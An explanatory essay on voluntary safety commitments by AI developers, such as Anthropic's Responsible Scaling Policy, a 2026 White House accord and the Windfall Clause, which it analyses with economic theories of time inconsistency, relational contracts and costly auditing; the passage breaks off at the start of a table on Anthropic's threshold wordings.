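# Ex Ante and Ex Post Commitments by AI Developers, and What Makes Them Credible

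## Promises that bind now and promises that wait for a trigger

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence make public promises about how they will test it, secure it and share what it earns. Most of these promises are voluntary, and outsiders can often rely on little besides the company's word. Some promises apply at once, while others take effect only after a certain event, such as a model turning out to be dangerous or a company growing enormously rich. This difference affects what outsiders can check today, who decides that a duty has arisen, and how much a company gives up by promising.

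On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on AI safety with US President Donald Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on the strongest models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to receive everyone's reports. The companies committed to all this "regardless of whether this is required" (webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026), and the duty applies without any further trigger.

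Three years earlier, Anthropic had made a different kind of promise. In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models for dangerous abilities. If a model crossed a stated threshold, the company would put stricter safeguards in place, and if those were not ready, it would pause training or delay release. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was below the threshold, so Anthropic did not yet owe the stricter safeguards when it published the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on British policy, called the pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in February 2026.

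### When the promise comes and when the duty comes

The accord is an *immediate commitment*, whose duty applies from the day the parties make it, or from a fixed date, whatever else happens. The 2023 threshold rule is a *conditional commitment*, whose duty arises only if a stated future event, the *trigger*, occurs. Many people in the field call conditional commitments "if-then commitments". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example: if a model can meaningfully help novices to make and use biological, chemical or similar weapons, the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time.

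*Ex ante* means before the uncertain event that matters, and *ex post* means after it. The terms cause some confusion here because developers make both kinds of commitment ex ante, before anyone knows how things will turn out. The two kinds differ in when the duty applies.

The Windfall Clause is a proposed contract in which an AI company agrees in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. GovAI's *The Windfall Clause*, a summary from the research centre that published the proposal, calls it an "ex ante commitment". The paper *The Windfall Clause* (2019) uses the phrase to mean that the clause should be in effect before any AI company has a serious prospect of such profits. Although the company would sign ex ante, any duty to pay would arise ex post. As *Democratising AI* (2023) explains, the company would owe nothing until its profits for a year exceeded a substantial fraction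 of the world's economic output.

Both kinds of commitment differ from a decision made after the event with no earlier promise behind it. A founder who becomes rich and then decides to give money away is making this kind of decision, and *Democratising AI* warns that philanthropy can be an inconsistent way to spread wealth. Safety decisions can also be made this way. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House meeting. OpenAI was keeping a conditional commitment if a standing rule required the halt; otherwise it was using its discretion and could have continued the rollout. The halt looks the same from outside in either case, but an earlier promise matters mostly when a company does not halt, because people can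 then hold the company to it.

### The seven parts of a promise

A promise that waits for a trigger has seven parts: who promises, who benefits, the trigger, the promised act, who judges, who may amend, and what follows a breach. A promise that binds now has all of these except the trigger. Most disputes about AI companies' promises concern one of these parts, often not the one that made the headlines.

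It is not always obvious who is making a promise. Executives personally signed the 2026 accord, but the duties fall on their companies. Joint promises also tend to give every signatory the same duties, whatever its business. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), a study of an earlier set of pledges that 16 companies signed in three phases, recommends tailoring commitments to each company or to its role in the supply chain. The promises are usually said to benefit the public at large, but members of the public have not signed them and may have no way to insist that they be kept.

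A trigger can be a number or a judgement, and Anthropic's 2023 threshold used both. A model would cross it by succeeding at half or more of a listed set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. It would also cross it by "substantially" increasing the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already allow. Two honest people can run the first test and agree on the score, but they could easily disagree about whether an increase in risk is substantial.

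The promised act deserves a slow reading, because conditional commitments often have further conditions inside them. Anthropic set out what it would do if a test came back positive:

- If the safeguards for the next level already existed, it would activate them and continue training.
- If they did not, it would pause and analyse whether the model was really near the danger line or the test had been too cautious.
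- After a false alarm, it would write new tests and update the policy before training resumed.
- If the model really was close, training would stay paused until the company had defined the next level and built the safeguards against theft and escape that went with it.
- If the model had already passed the line, the company would lock down the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) at once, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.
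- If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, the company would stop offering it to new customers and look for serious risks in existing uses.

This is far more specific than most corporate promises. The Dumfries House Principles, for example, include commitments to "a human-centred approach" to AI (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, 4 December 2026). It is much harder to tell whether a company has failed to follow such an approach than whether it has failed to lock down a file.

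The false-alarm branch also shows why it matters who judges the results and who can change the rules. Anthropic ran the tests, decided whether a positive result was a false alarm, and could then replace the test. Some such provision is sensible because early tests are crude, but a company in a hurry would also want one. The checks were internal. The board of directors had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to represent interests beyond its shareholders', and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer had to report to the board and the Trust every quarter.

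The 2026 accord has a better arrangement for judging compliance, at least on paper, because it calls for an outside auditor. Neither promise provides much recourse if it is broken. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism for the accord. Anthropic's 2023 procedures allowed staff to report non-compliance anonymously but included no outside penalty.

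### The developers and their safety policies

Three companies make most of the promises relevant here. Each has a *frontier safety policy*, a set of published rules for testing its strongest models and adding safeguards as those models become more capable. The first was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It defines AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of safeguards that get stricter as the numbers rise. ASL-2 covered Claude 2, and ASL-3 was the next level.

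Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, a "High" rating in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement requires security controls and safeguards. A "Critical" rating requires OpenAI to halt further development until its safeguards meet a "Critical" standard.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is built on thresholds called "critical capability levels". It also includes early-warning tests with their own alert thresholds. The 2025 version covers misuse, automated AI research, and models that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

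Anthropic (2026) credits its own policy with encouraging the other two companies, which adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers signed a voluntary undertaking to publish such policies, and 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. The policies are similar in form but differ greatly in what they commit developers to do. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compare, Meta and Nvidia both make if-then commitments. Meta's top tier requires the company to stop development, while Nvidia's highest risk score requires a detailed assessment and an independent committee's approval, but not a halt.

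### Eight commitments side by side

AI developers also make commitments outside their safety policies. From 2019 OpenAI capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest ones, and any surplus was to go to its nonprofit parent. It removed the caps in its 2025 restructuring. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling very capable AI, over four years. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board.

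Some promises also depend on what rivals do. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions substantially if a "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, was scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. By April 2026 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had a whole appendix on the subject, titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

| Commitment and promisor | Who benefits | Trigger | Promised act | Who judges | Who may amend | After a breach |
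|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSP threshold (Anthropic, 2023) | The public | A model crosses the ASL-3 threshold | Stricter safeguards, or a pause | Anthropic | Its board, after consulting the trust | Internal reporting |
| Windfall Clause (any company that signs) | Humanity broadly | Yearly profits above a set share of world output | Donate part of the profits | Accountants, then a court | The parties to the contract | A lawsuit, if someone has standing (the legal right to sue) |
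| Capped returns (OpenAI, 2019–2025) | OpenAI's nonprofit | An investor's return reaches the cap | Surplus goes to the nonprofit | Accountants, then a court | OpenAI and its investors | A contract claim |
| Compute pledge (OpenAI, 2023) | The public | None | A fifth of computing power to safety research | OpenAI | OpenAI | Lost reputation |
| White House accord (six companies, 2026) | Customers and the public | None | Four layers of controls and audits | Outside auditor and board committee | The signatories | No announced penalty |
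| Giving pledges (Anthropic's co-founders) | Causes the founders choose | In practice, shares they can sell or give | Give away 80% of their equity | Each founder | Each founder | Lost reputation |
| Trust-elected board (Anthropic) | The public | None | The trust picks most directors | A court, under company law | The company, under its governing documents | A lawsuit over control |
| Competitor clause (Anthropic, 2023) | The public and Anthropic | A reckless rival close to causing catastrophe | None: a release from other promises | Anthropic, consulting governments | Its board, after consulting the trust | No stated penalty |

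Developers often don't name anyone to judge whether a trigger has occurred, which leaves the decision to the developer by default. The competitor clause differs from the other conditional promises because its trigger lifts a duty instead of creating one. Lawyers and economists call such a term an *escape clause*.

A promise that applies now is not necessarily easier to enforce than one that waits for a trigger. OpenAI's cap on investor returns would apply only if an investor's returns reached it, and for years none came close, but the cap was written into contracts that a court could enforce. The compute pledge applied immediately, but it was backed only by OpenAI's reputation.

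### Why wait, and why not

The case for waiting is that developers cannot yet know what rules future systems will need. Anthropic modelled its levels loosely on laboratory biosafety levels, the highest of which deal with specific pathogens that already exist. A company writing rules in 2023 for later AI had no such system to study. Anthropic therefore defined only ASL-2 and ASL-3, and promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, because a complete set of rules "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". Its expectation of rapid change was reasonable. Language models in September 2023 were essentially chat interfaces, as Anthropic recalled in 2026, and by then they were browsing the web, running code and carrying out long tasks on their own.

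Duties that take effect too early also waste effort. The ASL-3 rules called for dozens of hours of attack-testing per topic by world-class experts, automated detection of misuse, and security that could keep out criminal and terrorist groups. Applying these measures to a language model from 2018 would have protected nobody. Similarly, a company can't carry out a promise to share a windfall until it has one.

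Bengio and colleagues describe a wider "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. A conditional commitment is meant to avoid this dilemma. The parties agree now on what evidence would be enough, and act when it arrives. The weakness of this approach is that it assumes everyone will recognise the evidence when it arrives. Anthropic has since reported that its pre-set capability levels proved far more ambiguous than it expected.

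The advantage of a commitment that binds now is that people can already check whether a company is keeping it. They can find out whether the company has hired an outside auditor, for example, without a theory of dangerous capabilities. A broken immediate commitment also comes to light early, while there is still time to respond, whereas a conditional one may look sound until its trigger is met.

This advantage is real but easy to overstate. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* found that, apart from one commitment on public reporting, the earlier pledges gave the public no way to verify what companies had done, and it sometimes disagreed with companies that claimed to have complied. An immediate duty is not much better than a dormant one if outsiders cannot check compliance. It may also demand little of a company. Rugaber and colleagues point out that signatories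 of the 2026 accord were already taking some of the promised steps, or had promised them before, and outsiders learn little from a promise to carry on as usual about what a company would do under pressure.

In practice, a conditional commitment depends on immediate ones, because a company that stops testing will never find that it has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's 2023 policy included several immediate commitments. The company promised to test for the next level's dangers after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort that also counts better methods), and every three months regardless. It also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training if necessary. That duty applied from the first day, when no model had come near the threshold.

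## Why a promise made early can be costly to keep later

In 2023, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause. A company that does this will be able to pause when the time comes, but it may still prefer not to. Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*: the plan that is best to announce today is no longer the best one to carry out later, even if nothing unexpected has happened in between.

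Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, use a flood plain to show why an early promise can be hard to keep. Suppose a society would be best off with no houses there, but if people did build them, dams and levees would be worth the expense. The government announces that it will never build dams. People can see that it will want to protect the houses once they are standing, so they build anyway, and then the army engineers build the dams.

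Patents have a similar weakness. A government offers them to encourage invention, but once a product exists, it is more efficient to withdraw the patent and let anyone make the product. A developer that promises to pause may likewise gain something at once, such as lighter regulation or recruits who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. By the time a model crosses the threshold, the developer has already had those benefits, and only the disadvantages of pausing remain.

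The algebra for two periods is short. Let π₁ and π₂ be the policies in each period, x₁ and x₂ what everyone else does, and S how well things turn out. A policymaker who waits until the second period can no longer affect x₁, and so chooses π₂ to satisfy

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0

A policymaker who could settle π₂ in advance would also allow for its effect on x₁, because people act in the first period on what they expect in the second. That adds a term to the left-hand side:

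(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The two policies are the same only if this term is zero, which means that nobody's early decisions depended on the later policy or that those decisions made no difference. The problem arises with promises that other people act on. If a promise to pause influences nobody, the developer loses nothing by deciding later.

The policymaker can end up worse off too. In Kydland and Prescott's best-known case, unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected, so a government is always tempted to push inflation above what they expect. People anticipate this and raise their expectations. Inflation ends up high and unemployment is no lower, so the government would have done better if it had been unable to choose the inflation rate. The committee that awarded the two economists the 2004 Nobel Prize said the problem affects many policy decisions,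 including tax rates.

This problem can arise even when no one is short-sighted or selfish. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker considers the whole future and has the same goals as the public, and Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the result holds even in a society of identical households. Replacing a company's executives with wiser ones would therefore not remove the problem, and neither would making the promise conditional. Kydland and Prescott note that their argument still holds when each decision depends on what people have observed by then, as in "pause if the model fails this test."

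An AI company is in one way a harder case than the government in Kydland and Prescott's model, because its shareholders' interests differ from the public's. It therefore has an ordinary conflict of interest as well as a time-inconsistency problem. Kydland and Prescott also assume that people can at least partly predict what the policymaker will do. A company gains nothing from an empty promise if outsiders expect the reversal, but if they don't, it collects the benefits and later drops the promise.

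### Giving someone a hold over you

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people escape this trap. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to free his victim. The victim would gladly promise not to go to the police, but both know that once free, the victim will have no reason to keep quiet. Schelling's solution was for the victim to confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose the secret if the victim talked. Giving the kidnapper this secret is a form of *precommitment*, in which a person removes or penalises their own later options so that others will believe them now.

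Schelling argued that the right to be sued helps a company, because one that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract. A published safety policy is a weak precommitment by comparison, since it leaves the company free to do everything it could have done before. It does make a reversal more embarrassing, but how much that deters the company depends on what it would lose.

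### The condition for keeping a promise

Many business promises work without a court to enforce them. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, call these relational contracts, meaning informal agreements that people keep because they value the future relationship. In one version of their model, an employer promises a worker a bonus for good work, but neither could prove to a judge how good the work was, so the employer can take the work and refuse to pay. If the employer does this, the worker never trusts the employer again, and the two then deal with each other only on terms that need no trust.

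The bonus is b, and the employer's yearly profit is D₁ with trust and D₀ without it. A sum received every year forever is worth that sum divided by r, the rate at which the employer discounts future money. The employer pays the bonus if −b + D₁/r ≥ D₀/r, or equivalently if b ≤ (D₁ − D₀)/r. Jonathan Levin and other economists have derived limits of the same kind.

Baker and colleagues leave legal penalties out of their model so as to study promises that no court can enforce. In practice the two usually occur together. Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, observes that almost all contracts rely on both external enforcement and self-enforcement. Adding an expected penalty gives a condition that applies to most of the promises in this field. A company that cares only about money keeps its promise if

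C ≤ V/r + pF

where C is the cost of keeping it, V the yearly value of being trusted, p the chance of a penalty for breaking it, and F the size of that penalty.

Suppose trust is worth $3 billion a year to a developer with a 10% discount rate, which gives it a present value of $30 billion. The developer will accept a delay that costs $20 billion, but will accept one that costs $40 billion only if the expected penalty, pF, is at least $10 billion. The table shows how the developer's decision changes with the assumptions, all of which are invented for illustration.

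| Cost of the delay | What trust is worth | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn | $30bn ($3bn a year at 10%) | None | Kept |
| $40bn | $30bn | None | Broken |
| $40bn | $30bn | $10bn | Just kept |
| $20bn | $15bn ($3bn a year at 20%) | None | Broken |
| $20bn | $11.4bn ($3bn a year at 10%, but trust returns after five years) | None | Broken |

A court would find it hard to impose an expected penalty of $10 billion. It would take a one-in-four chance of a $40 billion judgment, for example, or a one-in-twenty chance of a $200 billion judgment.

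In the usual reading of such models, which Baker and colleagues mention, the discount rate reflects both impatience and the chance that the relationship will end at some random date. If a developer's managers believed that each year had a 20% chance of bringing an upheaval that made reputations irrelevant, their effective rate would be about 30%, and trust worth $3 billion a year would have a present value of only $10 billion. People who expect AI to change everything soon therefore have less reason than most to protect their long-term reputations.

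V is also easy to overestimate. It is the difference between a developer's business with trust and its business without it, so a developer with $50 billion in yearly sales may have a very small V if its customers have no other supplier. Baker and colleagues show that a tolerable fallback can make a promise impossible to sustain, even when both sides would be better off with the promise. The company also knows its own fallback better than anyone else does. According to *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012), a promisor with the bargaining power wants to understate how well it could do outside the relationship, and then renege.

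In this model, the worker whom the employer cheats is also the one who punishes the employer. With a safety promise, those are mostly different people. If a developer releases a dangerous model too early, the public bears the risk, but the revenue comes from customers, many of whom may be delighted to have the model sooner. Employees and regulators may react more strongly, but V is worth something only if somebody reacts. The employment model also relies on repetition. The bonus comes due repeatedly, so the worker soon learns what the employer is like, whereas a developer might face its most important trigger only once. Economists who study lending to governments, whose debts courts often cannot collect, have spent decades examining how far reputation can make a borrower keep its promises.

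### Why the promise looks cheap on the day

The condition applies when the duty falls due, but the calculation is quite different on the day the company signs. If the trigger for the $40 billion delay has a 5% chance of ever occurring, the promise has an expected cost of $2 billion before discounting. If the trigger is five years away, discounting at 10% a year reduces that to about $1.2 billion. Signing is an excellent deal, because in return the company gains trust worth $3 billion a year, starting immediately.

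Signing is an even better deal for a company that would not keep its word. If the trigger arrives, such a company loses the $30 billion that trust was worth but avoids the $40 billion delay. Its expected cost at signing is 5% of $30 billion, or $1.5 billion. Sincere and insincere companies would both sign, so outsiders cannot tell from the signature whether a company is sincere. A commitment to a $40 billion delay this year would be more informative, because a company would sign only if it meant to go through with it.

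None of this makes a conditional promise dishonest. A fire insurer also charges a small premium to cover a large loss, and that isn't cheating. But the law requires insurers to hold reserves and lets customers sue them. Once a house has burnt down, the claim is no smaller because the fire was unlikely. Similarly, once the trigger has occurred, the 5% drops out of the developer's calculation, and the developer has to compare $40 billion with $30 billion.

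The cost is also likely to be highest when the duty arises, because a capability threshold applies to unusually powerful models, which are often unusually profitable. A four-month delay costs $4 billion if the model would add $1 billion a month in profit, and $40 billion if the model is far ahead of everything else on the market and would add $10 billion a month. Baker and colleagues find something similar in supply contracts. When the market price of a good swings to an extreme, either the seller or the buyer is strongly tempted to break their agreement, and a promise is safe only if it would hold under the largest temptation that can arise. The average cost of keeping a promise is therefore a poor guide to whether a developer will keep it.

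A lead also makes delay less risky. A developer that is a year ahead can pause for four months and still be in front, while one that is a month ahead may lose its place for good. A large lead therefore raises the profit forgone in each month of delay and lowers the chance of losing the lead permanently. Which effect is bigger will vary. But the lead can also reduce V, because a company that sells the only model of its kind can keep its customers even if they stop trusting it.

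### Incomplete contracts and the right to decide

One response to these problems is to make the promise more detailed and legally binding, but economists doubt that this can ever be done completely. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, and later Hart and John Moore, built a theory on the observation that nobody can write a contract that covers every future situation and what each party should do in it. In their theory, whoever owns the asset concerned decides what to do when the contract does not cover a situation, and ownership matters largely because it carries this right. Hart and Holmstrom, in *The theory of contracts*, describe the study of contracts and their imperfections as a way to amend the idealised model of competitive markets.

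Making a contract longer does not solve the problem. Baker and colleagues cite a 1,700-page contract between General Motors and the United Auto Workers that still had important gaps, which the two sides filled with informal agreements. AI laboratories are much less predictable than car factories.

Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic held a leftover right of this kind, the right to make the decision about false alarms. The worth of a promise therefore depends on who decides the cases that the text leaves open, as well as on what the text requires.

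Baker and colleagues add that ownership affects the temptation to break a promise. An employer that refuses to pay a promised bonus still owns the work, and the employee gets nothing. An independent supplier owns the goods and can withhold them until the buyer offers a reasonable price. With a safety promise, the public is in the employee's position, because the developer holds the model's weights and can release them or sell access whether or not it has kept its promise. Arrangements that transfer control to someone else when certain events occur are meant to change this.

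Grossman, Hart and Moore considered two businesses that can bargain over who should own what before they start, but members of the public have no such chance to bargain with an AI company. They also judged ownership by its effect on the two businesses' investments and joint profit, so their theory does not directly settle who should make decisions that put third parties at risk.

### What others can see and what they can prove

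Whoever has the right to decide also needs the facts. Contract theorists distinguish facts that the parties can observe from facts that are *verifiable*, meaning that someone could prove them to a court or other outside judge. In the bonus model, the employer and the worker both know whether the work was good, but neither could prove it in court. Their shared knowledge is enough for a relational contract, because the worker can tell when a bonus was earned and punish the employer for not paying it, but a formal contract requires verifiable facts.

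Many of the facts that a safety promise depends on do not meet even the lower standard of being observable to outsiders. If a company finds in private testing that its model gives substantial help to novices who want to make a biological weapon, outsiders may never know, so they can't sue over the result or withdraw their trust because of it. Publishing test results lets outsiders react. If an independent body repeated the tests under agreed rules, a court could also act on the results.

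In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) worked out what people can agree on when only one of them knows the facts and checking costs money. An investor funds a firm's project, whose return is uncertain. Only the firm learns the return, unless somebody pays for an audit. The two agree beforehand which returns will lead to an audit and how much the firm will pay in each case.

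Townsend proves that without an audit, the payment has to be the same whatever the return. If the firm owed $10 million after a good year and $4 million after a bad one, and nobody was going to check, it would always report a bad year. So the firm owes a fixed sum, and it can pay less only if it opens its books. Ordinary debt works the same way, since the borrower either pays the agreed amount or goes through bankruptcy, where outsiders examine its accounts.

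A promise to pause if internal tests show danger has the structure that Townsend rules out, because the company writes the report that determines whether its duty is heavy or light. A purely self-interested developer would always report that the model was below the threshold. An arrangement based on debt would apply the strict safeguards to every new model above a certain size, and a developer could escape them by paying for an independent evaluation that finds the model safe enough. The developer, which holds the private information, would then have a reason to ask for the check. Most frontier safety policies instead start from the lighter duty and rely on the company to report that its own model is dangerous.

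Auditing every model would be expensive. Townsend shows that random checks can leave both sides better off than a fixed rule about when to audit, which fits the way tax authorities work. Random checks can deter a developer if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain from hiding something. For example, if hiding a test result would save a developer $4 billion, a one-in-four chance of an audit is enough, provided that being caught costs at least $16 billion.

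Unlike Townsend's audits, which are always right, tests of AI models can miss abilities that turn up later. The firm in his model also learns its return without having to investigate, whereas a developer has to look for dangerous abilities before it knows about them. A capability threshold therefore needs to come with a commitment to test that applies immediately.

### Changing the promise afterwards

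Even a clear, provable promise can be changed later. *Renegotiation* means changing the terms of a promise after it is made, with the consent of whoever has the power to agree. In an ordinary contract, both parties must consent, so neither can change the terms alone.

Suppose again that the delay would cost the developer $40 billion, and that releasing the model at once would do other people $25 billion of expected harm. If those people held a contract requiring the delay, the developer could offer them $30 billion to waive it. They would be $5 billion better off, and the developer would save $10 billion. If the expected harm were $60 billion, the developer would not be willing to offer enough, and the delay would stand. Requiring consent therefore allows the developer to drop the delay only when doing so saves more than the expected harm to others.

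A promise to the public has no such counterparty. Anthropic's board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing the 2023 policy, but it did not need the Trust's consent. When a developer can amend its own promise, there is no delay in either version of the example, and the people at risk receive nothing. The amendment may also remove the legal penalty, because a company that has properly changed a rule has not broken it. That leaves only V, which applies only to the extent that customers, staff and officials treat the change as a breach.

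A regulator, a trust with a veto, or a contract partner such as a large government customer could hold the right to consent to a change on the public's behalf. Each might agree too easily, since whoever consents would not personally suffer most of the harm. A required notice period is weaker still, but it at least gives other people time to object before the change takes effect.

Renegotiation can also weaken the punishment for breaking a promise. Baker and colleagues assume that the injured party never trusts the other again. But if both sides lose from ending the relationship, both have a reason to repair it. A business that has built its products on one developer's model would hurt itself by leaving, and might well accept an apology and a discount. Watson's review covers models with different assumptions about how actively the parties renegotiate, and the choice of assumption matters a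 great deal here. The last row of the table above shows that if trust returns after five years, the trust at stake is worth less than $12 billion, too little to secure even the $20 billion delay.

### The case for leaving room to choose

A rule written early may turn out to be wrong, so flexibility has an honest use, even though it can also be a way to escape a duty. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies how to balance the two.

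Their example is a person planning how much to save, who knows that their later self will be tempted to overspend. But the later self will also know more, such as whether there are medical bills to pay. Let c be the amount the later self spends and k the amount it saves, and let U and W be the satisfaction from each. A number θ, which only the later self learns, measures how urgent the spending is. The planner wants to maximise θU(c) + W(k), while the later self will maximise θU(c) + βW(k). When β is 1 there is no temptation, and the smaller β is, the more the later self neglects the future.

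With two possible levels of urgency, the best rule depends on whether β is above or below the ratio of the lower level to the higher. If the levels are 0.8 and 1.2, the ratio is two thirds. When β is 0.6, the planner should fix one amount of saving and allow no exceptions, because a later self with no urgent bills would claim to have them. When β is 0.7, offering a choice between two amounts works better. In general, the case for a rigid rule is stronger when temptation is strong and weaker when circumstances vary widely.

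When urgency can take any value in a range, the best plan always includes a minimum level of savings that limits spending in the most urgent cases. Under a condition that many common probability distributions meet, the plan needs no other rule, and the person can choose freely above the minimum. Amador and colleagues explain that in the most urgent cases, the later self wants to spend more than any real emergency could justify, so allowing the extra spending has no benefit.

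They apply the same reasoning to a government that knows more than citizens do about the value of public services but wants to spend more than citizens would like. Under the same condition, the best constitution is a simple cap on spending. Similarly, an AI developer knows more than outsiders about its models and has stronger reasons to release them. The equivalent of the cap would be a safety minimum. A developer might choose its own methods and add whatever protections it liked, but never release a model above a certain threshold without a stated minimum of security.

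In this model, flexibility is valuable only because the later information is private. If an outsider could verify θ, the planner could write a rule for each case and avoid temptation. Better auditing of AI models would therefore weaken the argument for leaving decisions to developers, as well as help catch those that cheat.

Amador and colleagues assume that the planner knows how strong the temptation will be and how often each level of urgency will occur, and that the rule holds once the planner has chosen it. Nobody has good figures of this kind for AI, and most developers can amend their own rules. As a simpler test, a developer should bind itself rigidly when the expected loss from a wrong rule is lower than that from yielding to temptation.

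Suppose a rigid rule has a 30% chance of forcing a pointless delay that costs $10 billion, for an expected loss of $3 billion. Without the rule, the developer has a 20% chance of releasing a model it should have held back, causing $50 billion of harm, for an expected loss of $10 billion, so the rule is better. Now suppose the test behind the rule is so crude that it has an 80% chance of forcing the pointless delay, and the developer is more careful, with only a 5% chance of a bad release. The expected loss is then $8 billion with the rule and $2.5 billion if the developer keeps its discretion. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has argued against rigid safety commitments partly for reasons like these.

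The result also depends on whose losses we count. In the first case, a developer that bore only a tenth of the harm from a bad release would weigh $1 billion against the rule's $3 billion cost and prefer to keep its discretion. Amador and colleagues find the same gap when decisions have externalities, which are effects on people outside the decision. A planner who cares about everyone, they find, may want to impose a minimum that individuals would not choose for themselves.

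## Capability thresholds as triggers

A rule that requires safeguards above a certain level of danger works only if someone can tell when a model has reached that level. Frontier safety policies use capability thresholds for this. To put a threshold into effect, someone has to describe the threat, write the threshold, choose tests, judge the results, declare that a model has crossed it, and put safeguards in place. A company can weaken its promise at any of these steps without openly breaking it.

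### Who controls each step

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, Anthropic makes nearly all the decisions about its capability thresholds. The company identifies the threats. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the thresholds, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy does not name any tests that would settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, because Anthropic thinks it is too early to specify them.

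Anthropic's own experts assess the models and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. The board and the trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway.

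For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two lists nearly match for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known biological weapons, but they differ much more for models that automate AI research. For the latter, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to show that even a top-tier state could not use or steal a model to cause catastrophe. Its own plan is to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work, test its models' alignment, improve its attack-testing and publish externally reviewed reports. Crossing the AI research threshold therefore obliges Anthropic to do less than it believes the danger requires.

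Outside reviewers get involved late in the process. Anthropic must obtain a full external review if it has concluded that a model is over the AI research threshold and the Risk Report covering that model leaves out important information. The trust can also request a review, but had not done so when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

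The other two developers also judge their own models. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal advisory group weighs the evidence that a model has reached "High" or "Critical" capability, and the company's leadership decides. Google DeepMind runs its own early-warning tests, and its governance bodies review the response. An alert set below the dangerous level gives the company time to prepare, unless the next model jumps past both the alert level and the dangerous one.

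### When tests cannot settle the question

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its models knew enough biology to pass most of the tests it could run quickly and easily. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either, since answering questions about a pathogen is very different from growing one. Anthropic called this uncertain position the "zone of ambiguity".

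One way to get clearer evidence is to run a wet-lab trial, which studies people doing real laboratory work. Anthropic supported an extensive trial of this kind, but the results were still ambiguous. These trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Even a fairly large trial can fail to show whether a model helps novices. Suppose 100 novices attempt a difficult procedure with a model's help and 10 succeed, while 6 out of 100 succeed without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3.5 to +11.5 percentage points, so the model might be useless or might nearly triple a novice's chance of success. Researchers would need about 700 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

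In the meantime, a company's actions depend on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic's 2023 policy relied partly on tests with fixed pass marks. In October 2024 it switched to requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) required the company to act as though the model had crossed the threshold if it could not make that case. The company activated its ASL-3 safeguards on this basis in May 2025. The rule resembles the debt-like arrangement that Townsend's work suggests, because the developer has to produce evidence to escape the heavier duty.

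The rule is easiest to follow when the safeguards are affordable. Anthropic found that it could meet the ASL-3 standard alone at a reasonable cost, but it expected that higher levels might be impossible without help from governments or other companies. Anthropic had also hoped to use threshold crossings as evidence that rivals and governments should act too, but a crossing declared only as a precaution turned out to be weak evidence, because it showed only that Anthropic could not rule the capability out.

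### Four wordings of one threshold

Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI that automates AI research, because faster research could bring every other danger sooner. The company has reworded this threshold repeatedly.

| Version | What counts as a crossing | Change from the version above |
|---|---|---|
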